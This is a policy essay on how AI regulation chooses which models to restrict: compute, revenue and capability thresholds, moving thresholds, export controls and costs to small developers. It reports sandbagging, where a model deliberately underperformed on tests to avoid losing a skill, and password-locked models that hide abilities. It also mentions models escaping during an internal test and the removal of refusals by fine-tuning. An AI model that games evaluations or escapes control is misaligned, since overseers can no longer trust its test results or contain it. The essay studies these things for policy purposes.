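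*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, once a standard AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take just over five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach 10²⁶.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

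California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of these duties involve publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

Heim and Koessler make the best-known case for a compute threshold. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. The calculation is easy, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model. Cheating is hard because a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually gets a weaker model. A compute threshold also helps avoid protecting incumbents. Training with more compute costs more, so a developer that cannot afford an enormous training run falls outside the rule without having to apply for an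 exemption.

Heim and Koessler claim only that compute is a good first filter. They think regulators should use it to choose which models to examine, and should generally rely on other evidence to decide what the developer must do. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary.

### What a compute threshold misses

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

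A model can become more capable without much more training compute. Its users can let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. A developer can distil a stronger model into one that needs less compute. Fine-tuning can also improve a model, and usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

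They nevertheless recommend counting only the main training run, since fine-tuning adds little to the total and later users repeat it many times. The EU Act's recitals instead count everything the developer does to improve the model before release. The EU approach suits current training methods better, because developers now use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, than they did in 2024.

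Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. Their reply works for large, harmless models, since a threshold can select too many models as long as a later test clears the harmless ones. It does not work for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach that test.

Newsom raised this problem in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security,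 because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. A crude threshold does less damage when it triggers paperwork than when it can stop a release, so the two decisions are less inconsistent than they look. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges the gap this threshold leaves, conceding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

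The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, cited DeepSeek's latest models as an example of what the law misses. CAISI had found them much easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. But users can strip out an open-weight model's safeguards, so what they can do with it afterwards is a better measure of its danger than its resistance to jailbreaks.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. The pace for language models is probably faster. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed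 more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, describes this as bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute, and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" means the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. If they are, a threshold of 10²⁶ still catches Anthropic's most powerful models but misses others close behind them. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator would therefore need records from the developer or its cloud provider rather than outside estimates.

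But lowering the threshold could burden smaller developers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had opposed the May order, raised this objection on November 30 to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he also said that the cutoff was about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations behind leading models. Kaplan's figures suggest that this comparison is wrong for most Claude models and that 10²⁵ is closer to the frontier than Sacks thought. His concern about smaller developers is more convincing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. These numbers may be too high if outside estimates of compute run high. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover a growing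 number of developers with less money than those it was written for.

Regulators have reason to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, but also to raise it to reduce the burden on poorer developers.

Measuring the result of training instead of the effort could avoid some of this. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and more efficient methods lower it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code, among other things, so it leaves out much of the training that matters to a regulator worried about hacking.

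### Company size

Some people would regulate developers instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, for instance a billion dollars a year. They argued that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves between releases, including how it guards its weights and how it uses unreleased models. A developer may also produce dozens of versions of a model in a year, and with a rule for companies, regulators do not have to decide which of them count as new. Spending is easy to find in a company's accounts, and startups stay outside the rule.

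The Hugging Face intrusion in July supports part of this argument, because OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test and a rule about releases would not have applied. But regulating the company is not enough if the law leaves out the relevant conduct. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion, although OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million.

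Company size is a poor trigger for restricting publication. Once weights are public, the harm people can do with them does not depend on the developer's revenue. A startup's model can spread as widely as Google's. A size trigger would also require a large company to seek permission to publish a small, harmless model.

The choice of threshold can depend more on politics than on danger. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare startups. Two months later, an Assembly analysis listed raising that threshold among several changes made to satisfy opponents.

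Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10²⁶ operations or restructure to stay under the revenue threshold. Restructuring is the more serious problem, because it costs only legal fees, while cutting compute usually makes a developer's models less capable. SB 53 limits restructuring by counting the revenue of affiliated companies.

California may now make company size less important. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training and deployment. These standards could cover dangerous models from small developers, but they would also bring back the fixed costs that drive small companies out of a market. Company size remains a sensible threshold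 for duties such as securing weights, where bigger companies have more to guard.

### How a capability threshold works

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a capability threshold is easier to justify legally than a rule aimed at openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm rather than how a company licenses its product.

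The regulator first chooses a harm, which has to be specific enough to test. Engineers can design an experiment to check whether a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, but "a threat to national security" is too vague.

A capability threshold requires tests. The cheapest are sets of questions with known answers, which measure a model's knowledge but not whether an attacker could use that knowledge. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more realistic test called a threat simulation. For biological weapons, testers could ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift.

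Next the regulator sets a score, preferably before anyone has seen the results. Small experiments make this difficult. Suppose that ten of 40 novices succeed with a model and four of 40 succeed without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31. The developer can publish this model if the law restricts only models proven dangerous, but has to wait if the law requires proof of safety. An incumbent would therefore benefit from putting the burden of proof on developers of open models.

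The fourth step is to test the model. For an open-weight model, testers should remove the safeguards and train the model further on the dangerous task, as a malicious user could. It is harder to decide whether tests of closed models should count their safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and judge the risk of the deployed system, including its safeguards, a standard that favours closed models.

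The advantage is partly fair, since closed developers keep control of their models. But their safeguards also fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable, and thieves can steal weights. Testers should put as much effort into attacking a closed model's safeguards as they put into retraining an open model. Otherwise the closed developer gets credit for protections that nobody has properly checked.

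The last step is the release decision. Developers can release a model that scores below the threshold. For a model above it, the law needs to specify whether the developer must wait, release in stages or keep the weights private, and whether those requirements change if similar models are already public.

### OpenAI's test of its own open model

OpenAI carried out most of these steps before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in two areas, biology and cyber, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cyber, they trained it on capture-the-flag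 challenges, in which players break into a computer system to find hidden text.

The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classed as "High" risk in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly extended what was possible in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

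This is much better evidence than a test of the model with its refusals intact, but producing it took staff, training software and computers that OpenAI already had. A small open-weight developer would struggle to attack its own model this thoroughly, so a law that required it to do so alone would give large companies an advantage.

OpenAI's evaluation has two other limits. The company chose the harms, the tests and the comparison, and then judged whether to release its own product. The evaluation also measured the worst that its researchers could do with the methods of 2025. The weights are still in circulation, and people can combine them with better tools and training methods than existed then. For open weights, the score should include a margin for later improvements, though nobody knows how large it should be.

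### Where capability tests go wrong

Most errors in capability testing make a model look weaker than it is. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it takes skill. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that by early 2026, agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, while agents whose developers had carefully optimised their tools and instructions would solve 87%. A regulator who tested carelessly could clear a model that would perform far better for a determined attacker.

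Some models can also recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them, which is called sandbagging. Apollo's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse at arithmetic when it was given documents saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Retraining on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability. The further training in a worst-case test should therefore also expose some sandbagging, although the password-locked models were artificial and a more capable model might hide its abilities better.

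Tests are also becoming too easy. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers often justify a release by showing an upper limit on what a model can do. This requires a test that the model fails, so results can't show where a model's abilities stop once it passes every available test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise find that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them. Evaluations remain useful for clearing weak models, which fail easy tests, but are much less reliable for clearing strong ones.

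Companies often help design the benchmarks that regulators will use to judge them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that some developers specify in their own safety frameworks which capabilities call for action. SB 53 also leaves this choice to large developers. They know the most about their models, so regulators should not ignore them. But a closed developer could favour tests that give generous credit for safeguards, or a threshold just above the score it expects its next model to get. A company can also train a model on tasks that resemble a published test, which makes the score a poor measure of other abilities. If the test is for dangerous capabilities, the company may instead be tempted to train the model to fail those particular tasks.

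### Three hypothetical models

Thresholds based on computing power, company size and capability can cover different models, as a hypothetical case shows. A company with $2 billion in revenue trains a translation model with 600 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The model handles 200 languages but is useless for hacking. A startup with $30 million in revenue trains a code model with 60 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The code model can find and exploit software flaws better than most human experts, although it normally refuses to attack systems.

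The startup publishes the code model's weights. Three people download them and spend another 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the original training, on removing the refusals and improving its attacks. This would take about 13,000 hours on a single A100 running at half speed, and would cost about $26,000 if they rent chips at $2 an hour.

| Trigger | Translation model | Code model | Derivative |
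|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Capability test with safeguards in place | Cleared | Probably cleared, because it refuses | Restricted, if anyone submits it |
| Capability test after removing safeguards and retraining | Cleared | Restricted | Prevented, if the code model's weights stay private |

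Both compute thresholds and the revenue threshold cover only the harmless model. The example is deliberately unfavorable to these thresholds, since compute and capability usually rise together and few models as large as the harmless one would be useless for hacking. But the code model is plausible, since DeepSeek trained V3 with less than half as many operations.

The outcomes in the last two rows differ because of who first retrains the model to remove its refusals. If testers leave the refusals in place, the startup publishes the weights and the three strangers do the retraining. Testers who retrain the model themselves discover the danger while the startup can still keep the weights private. A regulator has almost no chance of testing the strangers' version, because people who strip out safeguards to attack others will not submit their work.

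If the code model is restricted, the startup could still sell access to it as a closed product, but it would then compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have more customers, more computers and more staff to watch for misuse. The capability test therefore restricts the right model but still pushes a newcomer into a business where incumbents are strongest.

### Using compute to select and capability to decide

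Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select models for testing, then using the test results to help decide what happens to them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also describes compute as a way to preselect potentially dangerous models for closer attention. Existing laws loosely follow this pattern. The EU Act requires evaluations of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ to define and assess their own capability thresholds.

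This arrangement clears the translation model, which a restriction based only on compute would have held back. But at either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, the first stage selects the translation model and misses the code model, which can break into computers. Nobody then tests the code model, so improving the capability test would not help.

A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would catch the code model. The first threshold should be low, because testing a harmless model unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one, whose publication can be irreversible. But fully evaluating every model above that threshold would be ruinous for small developers. The regulator could begin with a short automated test of coding and biological knowledge, and reserve retraining and threat simulations for models that do well on it. Weak models would pass within days. Testers can clear weak models more confidently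 than strong ones, so most of the uncertainty would remain in the expensive tests.

A compute threshold does not help much with derivatives. If a regulator counts only the compute the three people used themselves, they fall far below any plausible threshold. If it adds the compute used to train the original model, thousands of harmless hobby projects exceed the threshold too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification used more than about a third of the original training compute, far more than the thousandth used here. This is reasonable as long as somebody has tested how the original model behaves after retraining, because the duty then rests on the developer that can still prevent the harm.

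A two-stage rule must also cover the period when a model is waiting for its test. OpenAI proposes a legal deadline for CAISI's evaluation and would let the developer release the model if CAISI misses it. Under this plan, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. Release by default is tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it if a late result is bad, but dangerous for open weights, which can't be recalled. But if open weights had to wait until the regulator finished, an understaffed agency could hold back incumbents' rivals without finding anything wrong. A better rule would set a somewhat longer but fixed deadline for open weights and let the regulator extend it only if the first test had already shown a dangerous skill.

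Some dangerous models will fall below even a low compute threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models, and a regulator restricting publication would need a similar power. Incumbents could abuse that power by urging the regulator to investigate each promising open rival. The regulator should need test results or evidence of actual misuse before it acts against a model, and a competitor's complaint should not be enough.

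## Should a restriction lapse once similar models are already public?

Suppose a startup trains a model that can break into computers, and a regulator makes it keep the weights private. Six months later, a developer in another country publishes a model that does this equally well. Attackers can download the foreign model, so holding back the startup's version protects almost nobody. But the startup still loses users because of the restriction, and closed developers face one fewer free competitor.

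A moving threshold avoids this by restricting only models that are more dangerous than the best one already public. When someone publishes a better model, the threshold rises and the startup can release its own. This is a sensible default, but the regulator needs good evidence that the two models are similar. The United States has put moving thresholds in its export controls on AI model weights and on powerful computers. It never enforced the rule on weights, and it repeatedly relaxed the computer controls on weak evidence.

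### Marginal risk

The case for a moving threshold depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An analyst specifies a threat, estimates how large it would be without open models, and examines the existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk the published weights add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

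How much risk a newly published model adds depends on the baseline, which can be closed models or older technologies such as search engines. Suppose a closed model on general sale can find flaws in hospital software and no search engine can. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would add a great deal of risk compared with search engines, but less compared with the closed model. It would still add some, because the closed model's developer can refuse requests and ban users.

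Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps of risk assessment and made different assumptions.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and less powerful AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already released. The last condition is very close to a moving threshold. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology all supported marginal-risk analysis in their comments to NTIA, perhaps because it leaves the choice of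 baseline open.

NTIA (2024) advised the government to actively monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of models then available. It had little evidence that a restriction would be justified, but warned that such evidence might appear only after a dangerous model was public, since researchers mostly study already released models. It also denied that having one unsafe open model makes it wise to publish another.

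That advice concerned the systems of mid-2024. Open-weight models now match the hacking ability of the best closed ones within months, and Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. The evidence has also improved, since OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss measured marginal risk before release. But the baseline has risen too, so a model that would have added a lot of risk in 2024 may add very little now that anyone can download Kimi K3. US policy has changed less, since the August framework excludes open-weight models.

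### The 2025 export rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created export-control category 4E091 for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. Exporters had until May 15 to comply.

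WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the category began with models trained on 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning. BIS then excluded every model with published weights. It also excluded any closed model built on published weights if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. Finally, it excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model, which it also identified by training operations.

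Leaving aside the allowance for models built on published weights, a closed model needed an export licence only if

*C* > max(10²⁶, *C*ₒₚₑₙ),

where *C* is the number of operations used to train it and *C*ₒₚₑₙ is the number used for the largest published model. Suppose the largest published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ would be free of the control, and one that took 4 × 10²⁶ would need a licence. If another developer then published a model that took 5 × 10²⁶, the larger closed model would no longer need one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as allowing the scale to "float upwards".

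The licence requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for companies from a list of favoured countries. For most other destinations, BIS would refuse licences by default. When it issued the rule, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria.

This rule restricted closed developers but did not restrict publishing model weights, so it did not protect those developers from open-weight rivals. Its weakness was that it relied on training compute, which BIS considered a reasonable proxy for performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations, so V3 could not have moved the threshold however capable it was, yet an inefficient developer could have moved it with a huge but mediocre model. A moving threshold should therefore compare models by what they can do.

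On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A press release does not repeal a regulation, so the weight control remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Pillsbury, another law firm, recounts that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the order not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

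BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that category 4E091 has been removed. The new rule focuses on chips, including those in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The export-control list no longer has a category for advanced model weights, so it has no moving threshold for them.

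Commerce can still act against a single company, as it did against Anthropic in June over Fable and Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that no single legal regime squarely supported the directive. The letter gave Anthropic no test to meet, whereas under a moving capability threshold the company could have challenged the control with its finding that the public model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities.

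### Export controls on computers

A longer test of the idea comes from the 1990s, when the United States required licences to export high-performance computers to countries such as China and Russia because it worried that buyers would use them to design weapons. The government measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and presidents raised the licensing threshold as computers improved.

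| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers there (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| By the end of 2001 | 85,000 | Same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Same |

Presidents changed the controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002, and the limit rose nearly a thousandfold.

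GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) shows how closely the limits followed ordinary hardware. By October 1999, a single Motorola processor reached about 2,469 MTOPS, above the military limit, and a computer with eight Intel processors reached about 8,983, above the civilian limit. The new limits of 6,500 and 12,300 were just above the 6,250 and 12,251 that Intel expected four- and eight-processor machines to reach in mid-2000.

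The White House concluded that no limit could separate computers with significant military uses from those without. It raised the limits because it thought computers in this range were too widely available to control, without arguing that they were harmless. The same reasoning would support lifting a restriction on a dangerous AI model once similar ones are public.

The 1996 system left exporters to decide whether they needed a licence, and in 1997 several computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without one, as GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* recounts. That November, Congress required the president to submit a report justifying any change to the limit. Each report had to assess how far computers between the old and new limits were available from other countries. It also had to cover all their potential uses of military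 significance and the effect of those uses on US national security.

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, found the reports inadequate. The 1999 report covered availability and military uses, but it discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry instead of the effect on national security. It also implied more foreign competition than there was. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) concluded that the changes of January 2001 were "not adequately justified" either.

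The 2002 increase had even less support. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), it began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president then reported to Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one in May. Several of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one.

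Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign supply. They told GAO that the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies. Companies had warned that foreign competitors would take the market if the limit stayed. But Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no such systems to China, Russia or India in 2001. Commerce had approved 15 of the 16 export applications it received that year for computers at or above the old limit.

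The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough. The State Department admitted some gaps, but argued that the controls could no longer work because buyers could link smaller computers together. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that linked computers did not match a single powerful machine.

Because officials had to justify any change to the controls, they put their reasons in writing, and GAO could check them. But presidents still relaxed the controls four more times after GAO criticised the 1999 report. Officials also kept using MTOPS after government and industry had stopped considering it a valid measure. GAO suggested that Congress might require full compliance with the law before the executive changed or removed the limit again.

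The computer makers gained from exaggerating what was already available. Under a moving threshold, open-weight developers would have the same incentive, while closed incumbents would gain from playing down the public models. But a regulator can download an open-weight model and test it, whereas officials in 2001 relied on forecasts of servers that most of the named companies were not making. The threshold should therefore move only for models that are already public.

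### If everyone obeys, the threshold never moves

A moving threshold has another problem when it restricts publication itself. Under the 2025 export rule, any developer could raise the threshold by publishing a larger model. Under a release restriction, the threshold would rise only after somebody broke the rule or published from a country without one, because nobody else could publish a model above it. Open-weight developers who obeyed the rule would have to wait for that to happen, while closed incumbents kept selling access to equally capable models.

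The regulator could reduce this problem by also counting closed models on general sale, the other baseline that Kapoor and colleagues discuss. If testers posing as ordinary customers can get a closed model to carry out a dangerous task, attackers probably can too, so a similar open-weight model adds less risk. The restriction on an incumbent's rivals would loosen if the incumbent's own safeguards were weak, which seems fair. Mythos should not count while only selected partners can use it.

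A jailbroken closed model is not equivalent to published weights, because its developer can fix the jailbreak a week later and nobody can fix the weights. The regulator could wait to raise the threshold until the capability has stayed obtainable for some time, perhaps three months. If neither open nor closed models count as grounds for raising the threshold, only new evidence or an expiry date can end the restriction.

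### One careless release

The most common worry is probably that one reckless developer or foreign government could loosen the rule for everybody. Özcan and colleagues want decisions about openness to depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk rather than on precedent, so they would have reason to object to a rule under which one bad release permits the next.

Continuing to restrict other developers does not undo an unlawful release. The regulator can fine the company that broke the rule and still count its model as public when deciding whether the restriction should lapse. If it refused to count unlawful releases, honest developers would remain bound even though criminals already had the capability. The same applies to a foreign release, except that the regulator may have nobody to fine.

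This reply is weaker when a model is public but hard to find or use. GitHub, which hosts software, told NTIA that even material posted publicly online is obscure by default. A file on a little-known server may reach a few experts, while an official release with instructions and technical support could reach many thousands. Websites can also remove a model before many people have copied it, although users can keep sharing it directly. So the regulator should check that outsiders can obtain and run the model, and wait a few weeks to see whether it remains easy to get.

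A second release can still do some harm once a similar model is public. It may attract users who distrusted the first developer, and it gives people another model to modify. Those effects may justify monitoring, but they are a much weaker reason for a ban than the original danger was.

International agreement would help with foreign releases, but the computer controls show how easily such agreement breaks down. The United States coordinated its limits with 32 other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum on exports with military uses. In 2002, it raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without their consensus while the other members' limit stayed at 28,000, which gave American exporters a competitive advantage. Governments with strong open-weight developers could be tempted to do the same.

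### Cheaper and slightly better models

Two models can get the same score on a test and still differ in how much they help an attacker. Suppose a public model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of system, and each attempt costs $50 in computing, so a break-in costs $500 on average. If a new model has the same success rate but costs $5 per attempt, the average falls to $50. A threshold based only on success rate would permit the new model, even though an attacker with a fixed budget could carry out ten times as many break-ins with it.

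GAO similarly pointed out that weapons designers could already do much of their work on weaker computers, but that better ones let them solve harder problems more quickly. The argument over linked computers also applies to AI. An expert may be able to match a new model by combining several public models and tools, but the new model adds risk if it lets a novice get the same results without that work.

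The regulator can respond by comparing models on the cost and skill needed to cause the harm, as well as on test scores. This would close most of the gap, but it could also give incumbents a new advantage, because small developers often compete by making models cheaper to run and would be punished if the regulator treated every saving as an added danger. A difference in cost should therefore count only if it is large and concerns the dangerous task rather than running the model in general.

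Small improvements can also add up. Test scores vary by chance, so a regulator might allow a new model to score up to 5% higher than the best public one. If ten developers each use the full allowance in turn, the last model scores about 63% higher than the original, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. The regulator could prevent this by measuring the allowance from a fixed reference model and replacing that model only after reviewing the total increase in danger. Many small steps would then get the same attention as one large one.

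### A comparison that both sides can trust

Under the 2025 export rule, a developer could compare its closed model with published ones, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. It could also ask BIS to classify the model. Self-assessment is tolerable when developers compare the number of training operations. It is much less reliable when they compare capabilities, because the result depends on how hard the testers try.

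The regulator should run the same tests on the public model and the new one, and put equal effort into removing each model's safeguards and retraining it. Extra effort on the new model will make it look more dangerous than it is, which will benefit closed incumbents, while extra effort on the public one may make a dangerous release look harmless.

The regulator could make the comparison easier to check by keeping a public list of the most capable available model for each serious harm. Any developer could submit evidence that the list was out of date, and universities could download the listed models and repeat the tests. The regulator might have to keep some test questions secret to prevent developers from training on them, but it could still publish the rankings and the general method.

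An understaffed regulator might fail to update the list, as Commerce failed to study foreign supply in 2001, and every month of delay would help developers of closed models. So once a developer produces credible evidence that its model is no more dangerous than a listed one, the regulator should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to show otherwise. If it can't, the restriction on that model should lapse. Release by default would be reckless for a model with no public equal, but a mistake here would usually do less damage because attackers already have a similar model.

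A deadline may also help the restriction survive in American courts, which have long required officials who license speech to decide promptly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections.

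## Can small developers be exempted without exempting dangerous models?

The fixed costs of complying with a release restriction burden small developers most, which is a reason to exempt them. But an exemption would also allow the release of some of the models the law was meant to stop, because a model's weights are equally dangerous whoever publishes them.

A government can avoid most of this conflict by requiring small developers' models to be tested without making the developers pay for the tests. Most current laws take a different approach, and California's is close to the opposite.

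### What rules cost small firms

Suppose a full test for dangerous capabilities, including removing the safeguards and retraining, costs $3 million, and a developer publishes two models a year. Testing then costs $6 million a year, which is 20% of revenue for a startup with $30 million in revenue but 0.01% for a company with $60 billion. If the startup would otherwise keep a tenth of its revenue as profit, testing turns a $3 million profit into a $3 million loss.

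Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* found that the share of wages spent on compliance work was highest in firms with around 500 employees, 47% above the smallest firms and 18% above the largest. By these figures, the share is about a quarter higher in the largest firms than in the smallest. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three possible reasons: fixed costs, rules that vary with a firm's size, and uneven enforcement. The smallest firms' measured costs are probably low partly because many rules already exempt them. The measure also leaves out lost sales and firms that never opened because of the rules.

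A research brief from the Cato Institute (2024) warns that lighter rules for small businesses give them a reason to stay small, and that fixed costs discourage new competitors. Both problems would matter in AI, where the leaders' most serious challenger may be a medium-sized company that has outgrown its exemption.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers a closer comparison because it affected a digital industry with a few dominant firms. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked which outside technology companies more than 27,000 websites used in 2018 for services such as advertising and audience measurement. They visited the sites through a connection that made them appear to be in France. Within a week of the GDPR becoming enforceable that May, the websites' use of these vendors had fallen by 15%. The vendor market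 had also become 17% more concentrated, because websites were more likely to keep the large vendors, above all Google and Facebook.

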